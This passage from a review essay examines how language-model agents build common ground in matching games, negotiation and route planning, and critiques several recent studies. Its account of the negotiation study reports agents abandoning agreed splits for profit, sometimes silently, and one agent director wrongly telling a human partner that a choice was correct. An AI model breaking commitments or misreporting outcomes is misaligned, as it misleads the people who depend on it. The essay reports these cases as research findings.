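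In *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026) then asked five vision-language models, acting as overhearers, to answer yes or no to whether the two people meant the same landmark. The table gives results for the main model, Qwen3-VL-8B, when it could read everything up to the end of the current stretch of the route. The last three columns show how often it was right about each kind of expression.

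| Information besides the conversation | Answers "yes" | Aligned | Pending | Misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 59% | 69% | 47% |
| Both maps | 73% | 82% | 52% | 46% |
| Giver's map only | 79% | 88% | 44% | 37% |
| Follower's map only | 79% | 87% | 42% | 26% |
| List of landmarks on each map | 68% | 76% | 54% | 37% |
| Blank images | 18% | 22% | 91% | 87% |

With the maps, the model got better at recognising agreement but worse at noticing when the partners had not yet reached it. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model confusing potential common ground with established common ground. The maps show which landmarks both people can talk about, but only the conversation shows whether they have identified a landmark together. The model apparently took a landmark's presence on the maps as evidence that the partners already understood each other.

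The pictures matter because of the information they contain. A written list of landmarks had much the same effect as the pictures, while blank images or maps from an unrelated conversation made the model answer "no" most of the time. Giving the model only one map increased the bias, probably because it needs both to detect that a landmark is missing or appears twice.

With both maps, the model answered "yes" for 72.7 per cent of expressions, very close to the true share of 72.1 per cent, so it did not answer "yes" too often overall. The percentages imply that it wrongly reported agreement in about 1,760 cases and missed agreement in about 1,680. Its accuracy was 73.7 per cent, only slightly above the 72.1 per cent it would get by always answering "yes".

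First mentions are stronger evidence of the confusion. In slides for a conference talk, Li and colleagues report that the model answered "yes" for 55 per cent of first mentions, though only 33 per cent were aligned. A model that tracked the conversation should have been most cautious at first mentions, because the partners have had little chance to establish anything by then. By the ninth mention, the model answered "yes" slightly less often than it should have.

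Four of the five models answered "yes" more often when they had the maps, but Qwen3-VL-4B said it less often. Much stronger models might not make the same mistake, since all five were small open models and the Qwen models had their thinking mode off. Some of the apparent errors may instead be errors in GPT-5's labels.

### Keeping common ground outside the conversation

An agent that works with a partner for days may have more messages than it can read at once, so it needs a record of what they have established. In *Frame of Reference*, Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues (2026) tested such records with IndiRef, a set of 400 questions about human conversations. In half of them, two people moved separately through a set of rooms and described what they saw until they found each other. In the other half, two people compared slightly different pictures.

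The model answers as one of the speakers. A typical question is about the colour of the sofa "in the second house that I visited", so the model must track the order of events and who "I" is. Other questions identify things by their position or properties. Some depend on something a speaker only implied. For example, someone who asks "Does your bathroom also have yellow tiles?" has implied that their own does. People answered 87.5 per cent of a test sample correctly.

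Most of the records lowered scores. On the conversations about rooms, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 34 per cent with the full transcript, 31 per cent with a structured list of objects and events, 24 per cent with a summary, and 21 per cent with excerpts picked out by a keyword search. On the conversations about pictures, it scored 31 per cent with the transcript and 17 per cent with the structured list. With the list, it often merged the two people's pictures into one. These conversations were short enough for the model to read whole, so using a record could only remove information. A fairer test of the records would use a history too long for the model to read.

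In *Using Machine Mental Imagery for Representing Common Ground in Situated Dialogue*, Mohapatra, Romary and colleagues (2026) built a record of common ground during the conversation and tried drawings as well as text. After each message, a model decides whether the speaker has entered a new room, added something about the current one, or said nothing worth recording. It then writes a description or has an image generator draw a simple sketch, and keeps a separate record for each speaker. In the sketches, black outlines mark confirmed objects, red outlines mark objects whose position is unclear, and blue outlines mark assumptions. The program makes three versions of each sketch and keeps the one that best fits the facts.

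The table gives the percentage of correct answers to the 200 questions about rooms.

| What the model used | Order | Position | Properties | Implied | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 18 | 10 | 20 | 24 | 18 |
| Full transcript, text-only model | 32 | 38 | 40 | 40 | 38 |
| Stored text | 42 | 26 | 44 | 46 | 40 |
| Stored sketches | 50 | 24 | 44 | 58 | 44 |
| Both | 58 | 44 | 64 | 52 | 55 |

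Storing common ground helped here, and using both forms helped most. But the improvement over the first row exaggerates the benefit, because that model was unusually bad at reading transcripts. A text-only model of similar size did about as well with the transcript as the first model did with stored text. In the *Frame of Reference* tests, Llama 3.1 8B also rose to about 50 per cent on the same conversations without a stored record, once its prompt included worked examples and advice on distinguishing the speakers. The two studies used different models to mark the answers, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. With only 50 questions of each type, a difference of eight points between text and sketches equals four questions.

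One example suggests why stored text and sketches complement each other. A speaker described a bathroom with a red rug and, many turns later, another with a yellow rug and a red tub. When asked about the rug in the room with the red tub, the model with stored text answered "red", while the one with sketches correctly answered "yellow". A text summary can blur two rooms together, but drawing a room requires choosing a colour for its rug.

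Sketches are bad at recording what is not there and how rooms connect. When one speaker asked "It's not yellow?" about the partner's room, the question implied that the speaker's own walls were yellow. The program recorded nothing, so neither version could answer a later question about those walls. The sketches also did poorly on questions about position, many of which require working out which rooms are next to each other.

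These are all one model's private notes on a finished conversation between two other people. If two agents kept such notes, the notes would not be common ground by themselves, for the same reason that Anna and Ben's private slips of paper were not. They could become part of it if one agent showed its sketch to the other, who could then point out that the rug was in the wrong room. Mohapatra and colleagues also suggest that an agent could ask a question whenever its record is uncertain or contradictory. For instance, a red outline could prompt it to ask where the object is. They have not yet tested this in a live conversation.

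## Language models in repeated matching games

Agents that can reread their earlier messages have an exact record of every description they have used. This should make it easy for them to shorten descriptions over repeated rounds, as human directors do, because the matcher can look up what a short label refers to.

Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, found that the models of the time could understand descriptions shortened in this way but did not shorten their own. They used recordings of 54 human pairs describing the same four similar pictures six times. As the listener, a model read each human description, chose a picture, and then saw the right answer. GPT-4 chose correctly 89 per cent of the time in the first round and 91 per cent in the last. Without the record of earlier rounds, its accuracy fell from 88 to 84 per cent as the descriptions got shorter, so the record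 seems to have helped.

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus reached 100 per cent accuracy when each picture kept the same letter throughout. But a model can do this without using the pictures, by linking each letter to the words that went with it in earlier rounds.

The models behaved much less like people when they were the speaker and GPT-4 was the listener. Given only the rules, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Opus wrote longer descriptions as the game went on, while two open models mostly repeated themselves. When Hua and Artzi told the models to make each message shorter, the first three did so but kept introducing new words, so no label lasted. Their descriptions became both shorter and stable only when the instructions also told them to reuse words from earlier messages and then stick with the result, which was almost exactly the behaviour being tested.

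### Twelve baskets, four rounds

Zeng and colleagues let partners chat freely by text, whereas Hua and Artzi's speakers and listeners could not discuss a description. The director saw 12 baskets in order and described them one at a time, and the matcher had to put the same baskets in the same order. The matcher also had extra baskets so that the last few choices would not be obvious. (There were four extras according to the paper's main text, but six in its prompts and pictures.) Each pair played four rounds in the same roles, with the same baskets in a new order each time.

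The agents ran on GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode off so they would reply quickly. They had the full record of messages, and the prompt made them write a brief private analysis before each message. The human participants knew that their partner might be an AI but not whether it was.

The table shows the starting value for each kind of pair and the average change per round. A dagger marks a statistically significant trend.

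| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in all words | Change in words describing baskets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | about 80% | +4.0† | −74.9† | −36.6† |
| Agent | Agent | 18 | about 92% | −5.3† | +10.6 | −1.8 |
| Agent | Person | 17 | about 85% | −15.3† | −24.7 | −37.3† |
| Person | Agent | 22 | lowest of the four | −1.1 | −129.1 | −32.0† |

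Human pairs finished with accuracy above 90 per cent and took about four fewer turns each round. Pairs of agents began ahead of them but got worse, with accuracies of 92.2, 90.1, 84.4 and 76.6 per cent over the four rounds. (Each of these figures is impossible with 18 pairs and 12 baskets but possible with 16 pairs, so the calculation may have left out two pairs.) The agents used about three times as many words as people in the first round and did not use fewer in later rounds. Their descriptions contained around 450 content words a round, or about 38 per basket.

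One human pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket by the third round, using words the matcher had contributed. Another director referred to a basket as "the one we worked hard on last time", which would mean nothing to anyone else. By contrast, an agent director described a picnic basket in the fourth round in as much detail as in the first, mentioning its boxy shape, central handle and the lid that opened to the right.

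In the third round, the same director described a dark oval basket when it should have described the picnic basket. The matcher said it was placing the dark one but chose the picnic basket, which counted as correct. So a correct match does not always show that the agents understood each other.

### Repeating a description is not enough

To measure how far descriptions carried over from one round to the next, Zeng and colleagues used relative lexical overlap:

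overlap = content words shared with the previous description / content words in the new description

Content words are words like "basket" and "tall", not "the" and "with". Suppose Anna's first description is "a tall, open wicker basket with small loop handles at the rim", which has eight content words. The table shows the overlap for four descriptions she might give in the next round.

| Next description | Content words | Shared with the first | Overlap |
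|---|---|---|---|
| The same again | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |
| "the loop handles" | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| The same again, plus "and a dark stripe" | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| "the laundry hamper" | 2 | 0 | 0.00 |

Repeating the whole description gets the same score as cutting it down to a label. A new label gets 0, even if Ben understands it at once and they use it from then on.

Pairs of agents always had overlap scores of at least 0.6, while human pairs scored a little above 0.5. This does not necessarily mean that the agents entrained at least as strongly as the people, because a model that sees the same picture four times may write much the same thing each time, whatever its partner has said. Also, because the director never changed, the measure compares the director's descriptions with the same director's earlier ones, so it does not directly show whether the director took up any of the matcher's words.

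This explanation fits people less well because they also shortened their descriptions. A newcomer may not be able to identify the basket from "the loop handles", so a director who uses that phrase is probably relying on what the matcher learned earlier. Zeng and colleagues therefore consider overlap and length together, and conclude that the agents formed no conceptual pacts.

### People paired with agents

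People who directed an agent worked hard for poor results. One director described a basket as a front-facing rabbit with red eyes, and the agent, as matcher, asked whether it had little feet. The director mentioned the feet in the next round and by the fourth had stopped mentioning the eyes, saying "9 is the front facing rabbit with feet." The agent confirmed that it had placed the rabbit "with red eyes and little feet". The person adapted to the agent's wording, but the agent kept using both features.

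When the agent was the director, accuracy fell by about 46 points between the first round and the last, three times the average change of 15.3. In the first two rounds, one human matcher asked about the band on a basket that closely resembled another, and chose correctly both times. In the third round the director described a basket with a cat's face instead, and in the fourth it described one the matcher had already placed. The matcher pointed this out, but the director replied that the choice was correct.

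These agent directors did shorten their descriptions, mostly in the second round. But they also replaced more and more of the words, so the human matchers could rely less on what they had learned.

Accuracy fell three times as fast with a human matcher as with another agent, which is odd because the director ran on the same model in both cases. One possible reason is that agent matchers repeated nearly everything, as in "Placed the tall open cylindrical hamper-style basket" followed by its slot number, while people typed "done". The repetition was tedious, but it may have helped the director keep track of its place. Zeng and colleagues could test this by having human matchers send the same kind of confirmation.

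People rated agent partners much lower than human ones. On a five-point scale for whether the collaboration had improved, human matchers gave agent directors an average of 2.1 and human directors 4.9.

### Why the agents got worse

Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 "showed no hint of any ability to build common ground". The falling accuracy is weak evidence for this, because agent directors sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds. A matcher could understand every description and still put the baskets in the wrong places. Counting how often the matcher chose the basket the director described would separate the director's ordering errors from the matcher's misunderstandings.

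The instructions may also have discouraged the agents from reusing labels. In each round, both agents' prompts included the warning "Previous round feedback shows DIFFERENT baskets", although only the order had changed. The director was also told, correctly, that the program had reshuffled the positions, so it may have worked out that the baskets were the same. But an agent that took the warning literally would have had no reason to expect an old label to apply.

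The prompts also encouraged long exchanges. They instructed the director to wait for the matcher to confirm each basket, and the matcher to prepare a question about a distinctive feature even when only one basket seemed to fit. In three of the four rounds of the picnic-basket conversation, the director described the basket twice because the matcher asked it to confirm. The prompts did call for short messages, but these other instructions may have caused much of the confirmation that Zeng and colleagues call excessive.

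They also tried a simpler prompt, more reasoning and other models. Each row below shows the percentage of baskets that two agents matched correctly.

| Agents | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-5.2, main experiment | 92.2 | 90.1 | 84.4 | 76.6 |
| The same, simpler prompt | 100.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| The same, low reasoning | 100.0 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
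| The same, medium reasoning | 91.7 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| The same, high reasoning | 91.7 | 91.7 | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7 | 70.8 | 75.0 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.0 | 41.7 | 50.0 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 62.5 |

Zeng and colleagues ran each of these variations only once or twice, and in a single game one basket changes accuracy by 8.3 points. They see no evidence of common ground in the reasoning runs because accuracy did not rise steadily, but a pair that starts with 11 or 12 baskets right has almost no room to improve. Accuracy fell steadily in the main experiment but not in any of the three reasoning settings, and the high-reasoning agents ended with a perfect round. Reasoning may prevent the decline, though there are far too few games to be sure.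 It did not make the agents shorten their wordy descriptions.

The mixed pairs did worse than two copies of GPT-5.2. Different models may interpret descriptions differently, but one or two games are too few to show how large or reliable the difference is.

### Comparing partners with agents who never met

Two agents may use the same words because they have learned from each other, or because copies of one model describe the same figure in the same way. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, used pseudo-dyads to distinguish these explanations. (This is a different Wang from the one who tested models as overhearers.)

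Their human data came from 42 recorded pairs who played a tangram game aloud. Both partners saw a board of 20 coloured pieces. One described a highlighted piece, and the other tried to click on it. A correct choice earned a point and the partners swapped roles, while a wrong one lost two points and they tried again.

In the agents' version, 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents used two-letter labels instead of clicks. The agent describing a piece was not allowed to mention its label, and the program ended the session if it did. The agents used high reasoning effort and had a record of the earlier messages and boards. In this game, a round covers one target piece.

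| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds per pair | 78.3 | 20.1 |
| Rounds ending in success | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Turns per correct guess | 2.56 | 2.03 |
| Words per turn | about 7 | about 59 |
| Content words late in the session, compared with the start | about 30% | about 90% |
| Times each piece came up as the target | 3.93 | 1.72 |

Wang and colleagues report that agents failed more often in later rounds, when they had the most history to draw on. The way sessions ended probably explains this. All 45 sessions ended when an agent revealed a label, and there were also 45 failed rounds. After a wrong guess, the agents tried again in the same round. The failed rounds are therefore almost certainly the ones that ended the sessions, so each had to be the last round of its session.

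The number of turns is also a poor measure of the agents' efficiency. The agents needed at least two turns for a successful round, one to describe the piece and one to say "I know the answer!", and they averaged 2.03 from the start. People could click without speaking, so their average had more room to decrease.

Description length is better evidence that agents failed to become more efficient. When a piece came up a second time, people shortened their descriptions by 47 per cent, from an average of 29.0 words to 15.3, while agents shortened theirs by less than 4 per cent, from 71.7 words to 69.1.

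Wang and colleagues build a pseudo-dyad by matching rounds from two real pairs. Suppose Anna and Ben describe a green crown-shaped piece in their eighth round, and Cara and Dan describe the same piece in their ninth. If the two rounds took about the same number of turns and both succeeded, the method can combine Anna's side of the first with Dan's side of the second, as though they had been partners. It repeats this for other rounds from the same two pairs. Matched rounds must have the same target and be no more than two places apart, but the method relaxes the other requirements when it can't find a match.

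Anna and Dan have both talked about the crown before, but not to each other. This comparison is fairer than Garrod and Anderson's in 1987, because their artificial pairs had often been looking at different mazes.

Wang and colleagues then looked for words and phrases that both speakers used, ignoring very common ones and grouping close variants such as "angular piece" and "angular shape". For each type of pair, they estimated the odds that a turn contained at least one of these shared expressions, meaning the probability that it did divided by the probability that it did not.

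| | Odds for real pairs divided by odds for pseudo-dyads | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6.85 | 6.51 to 7.20 |
| Agents | 1.26 | 0.99 to 1.61 |

In real human pairs, about one turn in five contained a shared expression. The odds were 6.85 times as high as in human pseudo-dyads, which pair speakers who never exchanged a message. This implies that roughly one pseudo-dyad turn in 28 contained a shared expression. Agents used shared expressions about as often whether or not they had interacted, in an average of 97.9 per cent of turns in real pairs and 98.2 per cent in pseudo-dyads.

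### How much the comparison shows

A turn of 59 words is likely to contain something the other agent has also said, so partnership can raise the measure only slightly. Even if conversation raised the odds of shared wording as much for agents as for people, the share of turns containing it would rise only from 98.2 to 99.7 per cent. The confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out an effect that large. But an agent that adopted its partner's name for the crown would hardly change the result if its turns already contained other shared words. Comparing only the main label in each description would be a better test.

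The human ratio of 6.85 is probably too high, partly because real human pairs played an average of 78 rounds, while the human pseudo-dyads had fewer than 10. Speakers have more chances to use the same expression in a longer conversation, and each shared expression can count in many turns. The difference in length was much smaller for agents, whose real pairs averaged 20 rounds and pseudo-dyads 12. Cutting the real conversations down to the matched rounds would remove this problem.

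The other reason is that agents in a pseudo-dyad had described exactly the same piece, and all the agents saw boards from a single human session. The method matched human rounds only by shape, so one speaker might have described a large red piece and the other a small blue one. People in pseudo-dyads therefore had less reason to use the same words.

Neither problem explains why real human partners used more shared expressions as they went on. The proportion of their turns containing one rose from about 10 per cent in the first few rounds to over 30 per cent by round 30. For agents, the proportion stayed near 100 per cent throughout.

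Wang and colleagues discuss several objections to their study. The most obvious is that the agents faced no penalty for long messages. They reply that the instructions didn't ask people to be brief either, and that a lack of pressure to be brief might explain the long descriptions but not the lack of a difference between real and artificial partners. The first reply overlooks that people had only 15 minutes to score as many points as they could, and talking used up that time. The second is weakened because the long descriptions pushed the measure so close to its maximum.

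The agents' sessions were also short, and each piece came up less than half as often as it did for people. Wang and colleagues respond that the contrast is already clear the second time a piece comes up. This is a good response when it comes to shortening, since people had cut nearly half their words by then, but it doesn't show what agents would do by the fourth or fifth mention, when a pact might be firmer.

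They tested only GPT-5, after two other models failed their preliminary checks. To support a broader conclusion, they cite the wordy models in Hua and Artzi's study. They also cite *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025), in which training models to balance success against length shortened their messages. These results make it plausible that wordiness is common among models, but they don't show that other models would also sound as much like strangers as like their own partners.

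### Agents that learned from each other

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* that pairs of GPT-5 agents improved substantially at a repeated matching game. Partners took turns describing ten tangrams, each of which appeared once in each of five blocks. The matcher chose a figure but could not reply, and both partners then saw the right answer.

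| | Accuracy in first block | Accuracy in last block | Words in first block | Words in last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two agents | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| Person and agent | 54% | about 70% | between the other two | about 30 |

Identical training was not enough for the agents to understand each other, since they got nearly half the figures wrong in the first block. In the second block they got 86 per cent right. They must have learned which description went with which figure, so they did use their shared history to understand each other, though not to shorten their descriptions.

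A matcher could have done this by finding an earlier description with similar wording and choosing the same figure again. This is a simple use of precedent, which people also rely on. It works best when the director changes the wording very little, so a partner with an exact record of earlier descriptions may benefit from long, repetitive ones.

Agents also had about twice as much word overlap as people by the end. Jones and colleagues divided the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both descriptions, so dropping words lowers the score. Anna's change from eight content words to "the loop handles" would score 2/8, or 0.25. This shortening may have lowered the human scores, especially in the early blocks, when people's descriptions were shrinking fastest.

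Several differences could explain why these agents improved while Zeng and colleagues' did not. These agents learned the answer after every choice rather than after each round of 12. They also got nearly the same instructions as the human players, used a little reasoning, and could not describe figures in the wrong order because the program marked each target. I expect the immediate feedback mattered most, but nobody has varied these features one at a time.

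Mixed pairs also improved, but far less. People mostly compared the figures to familiar things, while GPT-5 described their geometry. Jones and colleagues classed 68 per cent of descriptions in human pairs as analogies, compared with 5 per cent in pairs of agents. In a second experiment, they told GPT-5 to use short analogies and to shorten them over time, so that "leaping dancer" followed by a list of body parts might become "leaping dancer". With this prompt, its human partners took it for a person 59 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent with the original prompt.

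The mixed human-agent pairs came to use descriptions about as short as those of human pairs, but their accuracy and word overlap stayed lower. Two agents with the same prompt were both brief and accurate, though Jones and colleagues had not planned that comparison. Long messages were therefore not the main obstacle between people and agents. Jones and colleagues suggest that people and agents see different things in the figures, so a resemblance that seems obvious to one may not help the other.

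Some earlier models had trouble with the figures even when paired with each other. In *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game* (Zhao and Conwell, 2025), the accuracy of agent pairs stayed between 10 and 30 per cent over six rounds, while people's rose from 78 to 96 per cent. The five models included GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, according to *TRACE* (Bingham, 2026). The directors' first descriptions seemed largely accurate, which suggests that the matchers had trouble connecting words to shapes. Agents that rarely find the right figure have few successes to base a label on, so we can infer little from these results about whether they could form a pact.

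The newest models in any of these games date from late 2025, and none of the experiments changed an agent's partner partway through, as Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark did with people. An experimenter could let two agents reach 99 per cent accuracy, then replace the matcher with a copy that has no record of the game. If accuracy fell towards 56 per cent, the agents' success would depend on what that pair had learned together, but if it stayed high, their descriptions would work for any copy of the model. With agents that use short labels, the same test would also show whether the director detects that the labels are new to its partner.

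## Prompting, training and added software that help agents agree

Agents can understand each other's descriptions and still fail to agree on what to do. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate over shared resources, and varied whether the agents could talk, what they remembered and what their prompts told them about each other.

The two agents buy from a shared, limited stock of resources such as wood and stone. Each has its own budget and three private projects, such as one that turns three wood and two stone into 50 points. In each of four rounds, both agents can send up to five messages before they submit their purchases at the same time. If their combined purchases exceed the stock of any resource, neither scores.

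Some projects compete more than others for a shared stock. Suppose Anna and Ben could each earn 100 points with the whole stock to themselves. If their best joint plan earns 200, both can have everything they want, but if it earns only 100, at least one of them has to give up a lot. Yao and colleagues used games in which the best joint total was about 100, 80 or 50 per cent of the sum of what each agent could earn with the whole stock.

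They kept only games in which every model, working alone with all the information, had found the best joint plan at the first attempt. (One success doesn't guarantee another, so some later failures may still be ordinary planning mistakes.)

Two copies of the same model did much better when they could exchange messages. Their share of the best joint total rose from 18 to 63 per cent in the most competitive games and from 57 to 87 per cent in the fully compatible ones. Even with messages, they found the best plan in only 33 per cent of rounds in the most competitive games and 70 per cent in the compatible ones. Yao and colleagues write that pairs "consistently fail" to reach the best plans. That is too strong, since pairs reached the best plan in at least one round in 82 per cent of all games.

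### What went wrong, and what a fuller prompt changed

Yao and colleagues describe four kinds of failure, including the loss of shared history. When the program wiped one agent's memory after each round, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash found the best plan 6 to 8 percentage points less often, though Claude 4.5 Sonnet did slightly better.

But memory also made pairs more likely to repeat choices they could have improved on. After an acceptable but suboptimal round, pairs with intact memories repeated exactly the same purchases 41 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the others.

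Agents also split a resource equally when an unequal split would have earned more. This is weak evidence that splitting equally is a harmful habit, because rounds with an equal split fell short of the best plan about as often as rounds overall. The rates were 49 per cent for equal splits and about 48 per cent for all rounds, the latter inferred from the study's other figures.

Finally, agents broke agreements. A language model that labelled the conversations found an abandoned agreement in 42 per cent of the rounds where the pair asked for too much. In some, an agent worked out a new plan in its private notes without mentioning the split it had proposed. In others, an agent dropped the deal after noticing a more profitable purchase. Forgetting a proposal is a failure of common ground, but an agent that drops a deal for profit may still remember it. Yao and colleagues leave separating these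 two causes to future work.

They then put both agents' projects in both prompts, in 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini.

| Percentage of | Projects private | Projects in both prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Best joint total earned | 79.6 | 85.3 |
| Rounds with the best plan | 52.9 | 50.0 |
| Rounds asking for too much | 12.3 | 8.1 |
| Rounds with an equal split that fell short | 5.0 | 1.7 |
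| Improvable plans repeated unchanged | 23.1 | 46.7 |
| Rounds with a mistaken idea of the partner's situation | 37.5 | 1.0 |
| Rounds with an abandoned agreement | 14.8 | 13.8 |

The fuller prompt almost eliminated mistakes about the partner's situation, but agents broke agreements about as often as before and were more likely to stick with a mediocre plan. Yao and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is making and carrying out a joint plan, rather than a lack of information.

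But the prompts may not have contained all the relevant information. In a further 12 games, Yao and colleagues also revealed how each agent was scored, which suggests that the larger test had left this out. An agent that doesn't know what its partner's projects are worth can't work out the best joint plan. With the scoring revealed, agents found the best plan in 65 per cent of rounds, but 12 games are too few for a firm conclusion. The choice of models also made the test less demanding than Yao and colleagues say. In their own results for the most competitive games, Qwen and Claude did worse than the pair they chose, which they describe as the weakest mixed pair.

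### Teaching a model to shorten what it repeats

A prompt can tell agents how to talk, as well as giving them facts about each other as the fuller prompt did. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) used a text-only matching game to compare instructions with training. The director had to describe one of four household items, such as a dustpan, without using its name.

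Telling four models that every word had a cost barely shortened their messages. Telling them to be briefer each round worked better, but three of the four kept introducing new words. Only telling them exactly how to reuse old words made their descriptions both short and stable, as in Hua and Artzi's earlier game with pictures.

To build the training data, Hua and colleagues used another program to find people and things that characters mention repeatedly in 2,000 television scripts. In one script, the radio host Frasier talks about "the Seattle Christmas parade" and later signs off with "see you at the parade". They wrote a second version of the later line with the full name, and trained the model to prefer the short one. For first mentions they did the reverse, so that the model would not say "the parade" before anyone had heard of it. This produced about 11,100 pairs of lines for repeated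 mentions and 10,100 for first mentions.

The model first learned to write a special marker before anything it was mentioning again. At this stage, the training penalised changes to its other predictions, to preserve its general abilities. It then learned from the pairs by minimising this loss:

loss = σ(*r* of the rejected line) − σ(*r* of the preferred line)

*r* = 0.1 × ln(probability of the line now / its probability before this training)

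The function σ(*r*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start, both values of *r* are 0, so the loss is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If training doubles the probability of "see you at the parade" and halves that of the longer line, the values of *r* become 0.069 and −0.069, and the loss falls to about 0.483 − 0.517, or −0.035.

A more common method, direct preference optimisation, rewards only a wider gap in probability between the preferred and rejected lines, so it can make the preferred line less likely as long as the rejected line's probability falls faster. This is a known risk when the lines differ by only a few words, as they do here. The loss that Hua and colleagues used also rewards raising the probability of the preferred line.

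Over six rounds of the game, the trained Gemma model shortened its messages by 26 per cent, from 42 characters to 31, and the trained Llama model by 14 per cent. For example, Gemma first described a bowl by its shape, its colour and its size relative to the plates and the pot, but by the end called it "the round thing". The listener, GPT-4o-mini, also became more accurate. Neither model had trained on matching games, so what they learned was not specific to those games.

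People shortened what they wrote to an average of 17 characters. Hua and colleagues left out of that average the 35.5 per cent of participants who kept changing their wording, because they thought these participants had misread the instructions. If some of them normally talk that way, the human standard is too high.

A model learns from the training examples that later mentions are usually shorter, whether or not the listener has understood. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that speakers sometimes need to return to a fuller description when a listener is confused, but they did not train the models to do this.

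### Rewarding a short message only if it works

The method in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* does take the listener into account. A speaker model writes four descriptions of the same picture at the same point in a game, and a listener model makes a guess from each. Training then favors the shortest successful description over every description that was longer or failed.

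Suppose two of the descriptions are "the ice skater with both arms out in front" (nine words) and "the ice skater" (three words), and another figure also looks a little like a skater. The table shows which description each training rule would favor.

| The listener finds the figure from | Reward success only | Reward brevity only | Reward both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long message only | Long | Short | Long |
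| Both messages | No preference | Short | Short |
| Neither message | No preference | Short | No preference |

Early in a game, the listener may need a description that mentions the arms. Once the pair have used that longer description successfully, the short one may be enough, and training that rewards both success and brevity then favours it. Under this rule, saving words never makes up for a wrong guess. But each message's score depends on a single guess, so a risky label that happens to work counts as a full success.

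With human listeners, the trained model's messages about photographs became 41 per cent shorter over the game, while the listeners' success rose by 16 per cent. For tangrams, messages became 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent. A model trained for success alone made its messages 7 per cent longer. Training for brevity alone produced short messages about photographs, but another model, GPT-5-mini, had an accuracy close to chance when using them.

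Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, warn that a model can repeat wording without sharing a plan or goal with its partner, so the listeners' performance is better evidence of common ground than the wording. By the fourth time a photograph came up, people responded 52 per cent faster to the trained model's descriptions.

But these people had played from the first round, as had the listener in the household-items game, so their results do not show whether someone who joined late could follow the short labels. Like Schober and Clark's late overhearers, a newcomer might not know what "the round thing" meant. An experimenter could test this by giving new listeners the final messages with and without the earlier record.

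### Tracking the partner's knowledge with software

Developers can also add software that tracks the task while the language model generates the dialogue. *Collaborative Problem-Solving in an Optimization Game* (Jeknić, Duchnowski and Koller, 2025) tested this approach with a route-planning game.

Two players have to visit six rooms together, each exactly once, and return to the start. They collect coins in the hallways, but each sees only their own coins. They share the total, so they want the route with the most coins overall. Suppose these are three possible next rooms:

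| Next room | Anna's coins | Ben's coins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Bathroom | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Attic | 7 | 6 | 13 |

Based only on their own coins, Anna would choose the kitchen and Ben would choose the bathroom, but the attic is the best next step for the pair. That step may still not be part of the best complete route, because it affects which hallways they can use later. Six rooms allow 60 round trips if direction doesn't matter.

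Jeknić and colleagues started with GPT-4o and a detailed prompt, then added software in stages. They first added a record of the partner's coins, which a second language-model component updated from the partner's messages. They then replaced a running list of the agent's own actions with lists of the rooms the players had agreed on and those still to visit. Finally, they added a program that calculates the best route from the coins known so far. Two copies of each version played 100 games.

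| Version | Valid route | Best route |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 71% | 28% |
| With a record of the partner's coins | 65% | 25% |
| With lists of rooms as well | 86% | 17% |
| With the route calculator as well | 98% | 45% |

The record of the partner's coins did not improve the results by itself, and the small drop could be due to chance. The large improvement came only with the route calculator, which needs the partner's coins to work. The agents may therefore have had trouble using what they knew about each other as well as remembering it. Like the notes on rooms that Mohapatra and colleagues' model kept, this record was private, so the partner could not correct a mistake in it.

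Even with an exact calculator, fewer than half the routes were the best possible. One likely reason is that agents usually agreed on one room at a time, as in the example conversation in their prompt. The calculator counted unknown coins as zero and had to keep every room the agents had already agreed on, so an early choice based on incomplete information could rule out the best route. The house has only 15 hallways, so each agent could begin by sending all 15 coin counts, and the calculator could then find the best route before they agreed on any rooms.

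With human partners, the full version found the best route in 20 per cent of 50 games, compared with 10 per cent for plain GPT-4o. It scored at least 90 out of 100 in 32 per cent of games, compared with 26 per cent. These are differences of five and three games, so they may be due to chance. The full version also completed fewer games (76 per cent, compared with 88). Jeknić and colleagues attribute this to sampling, because they ran its games on a weekday and the plain model's at a weekend. Most of the unfinished games were not completed because people did not press the submit button or hardly talked to the agent.

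### Interrupting a group that agrees too soon

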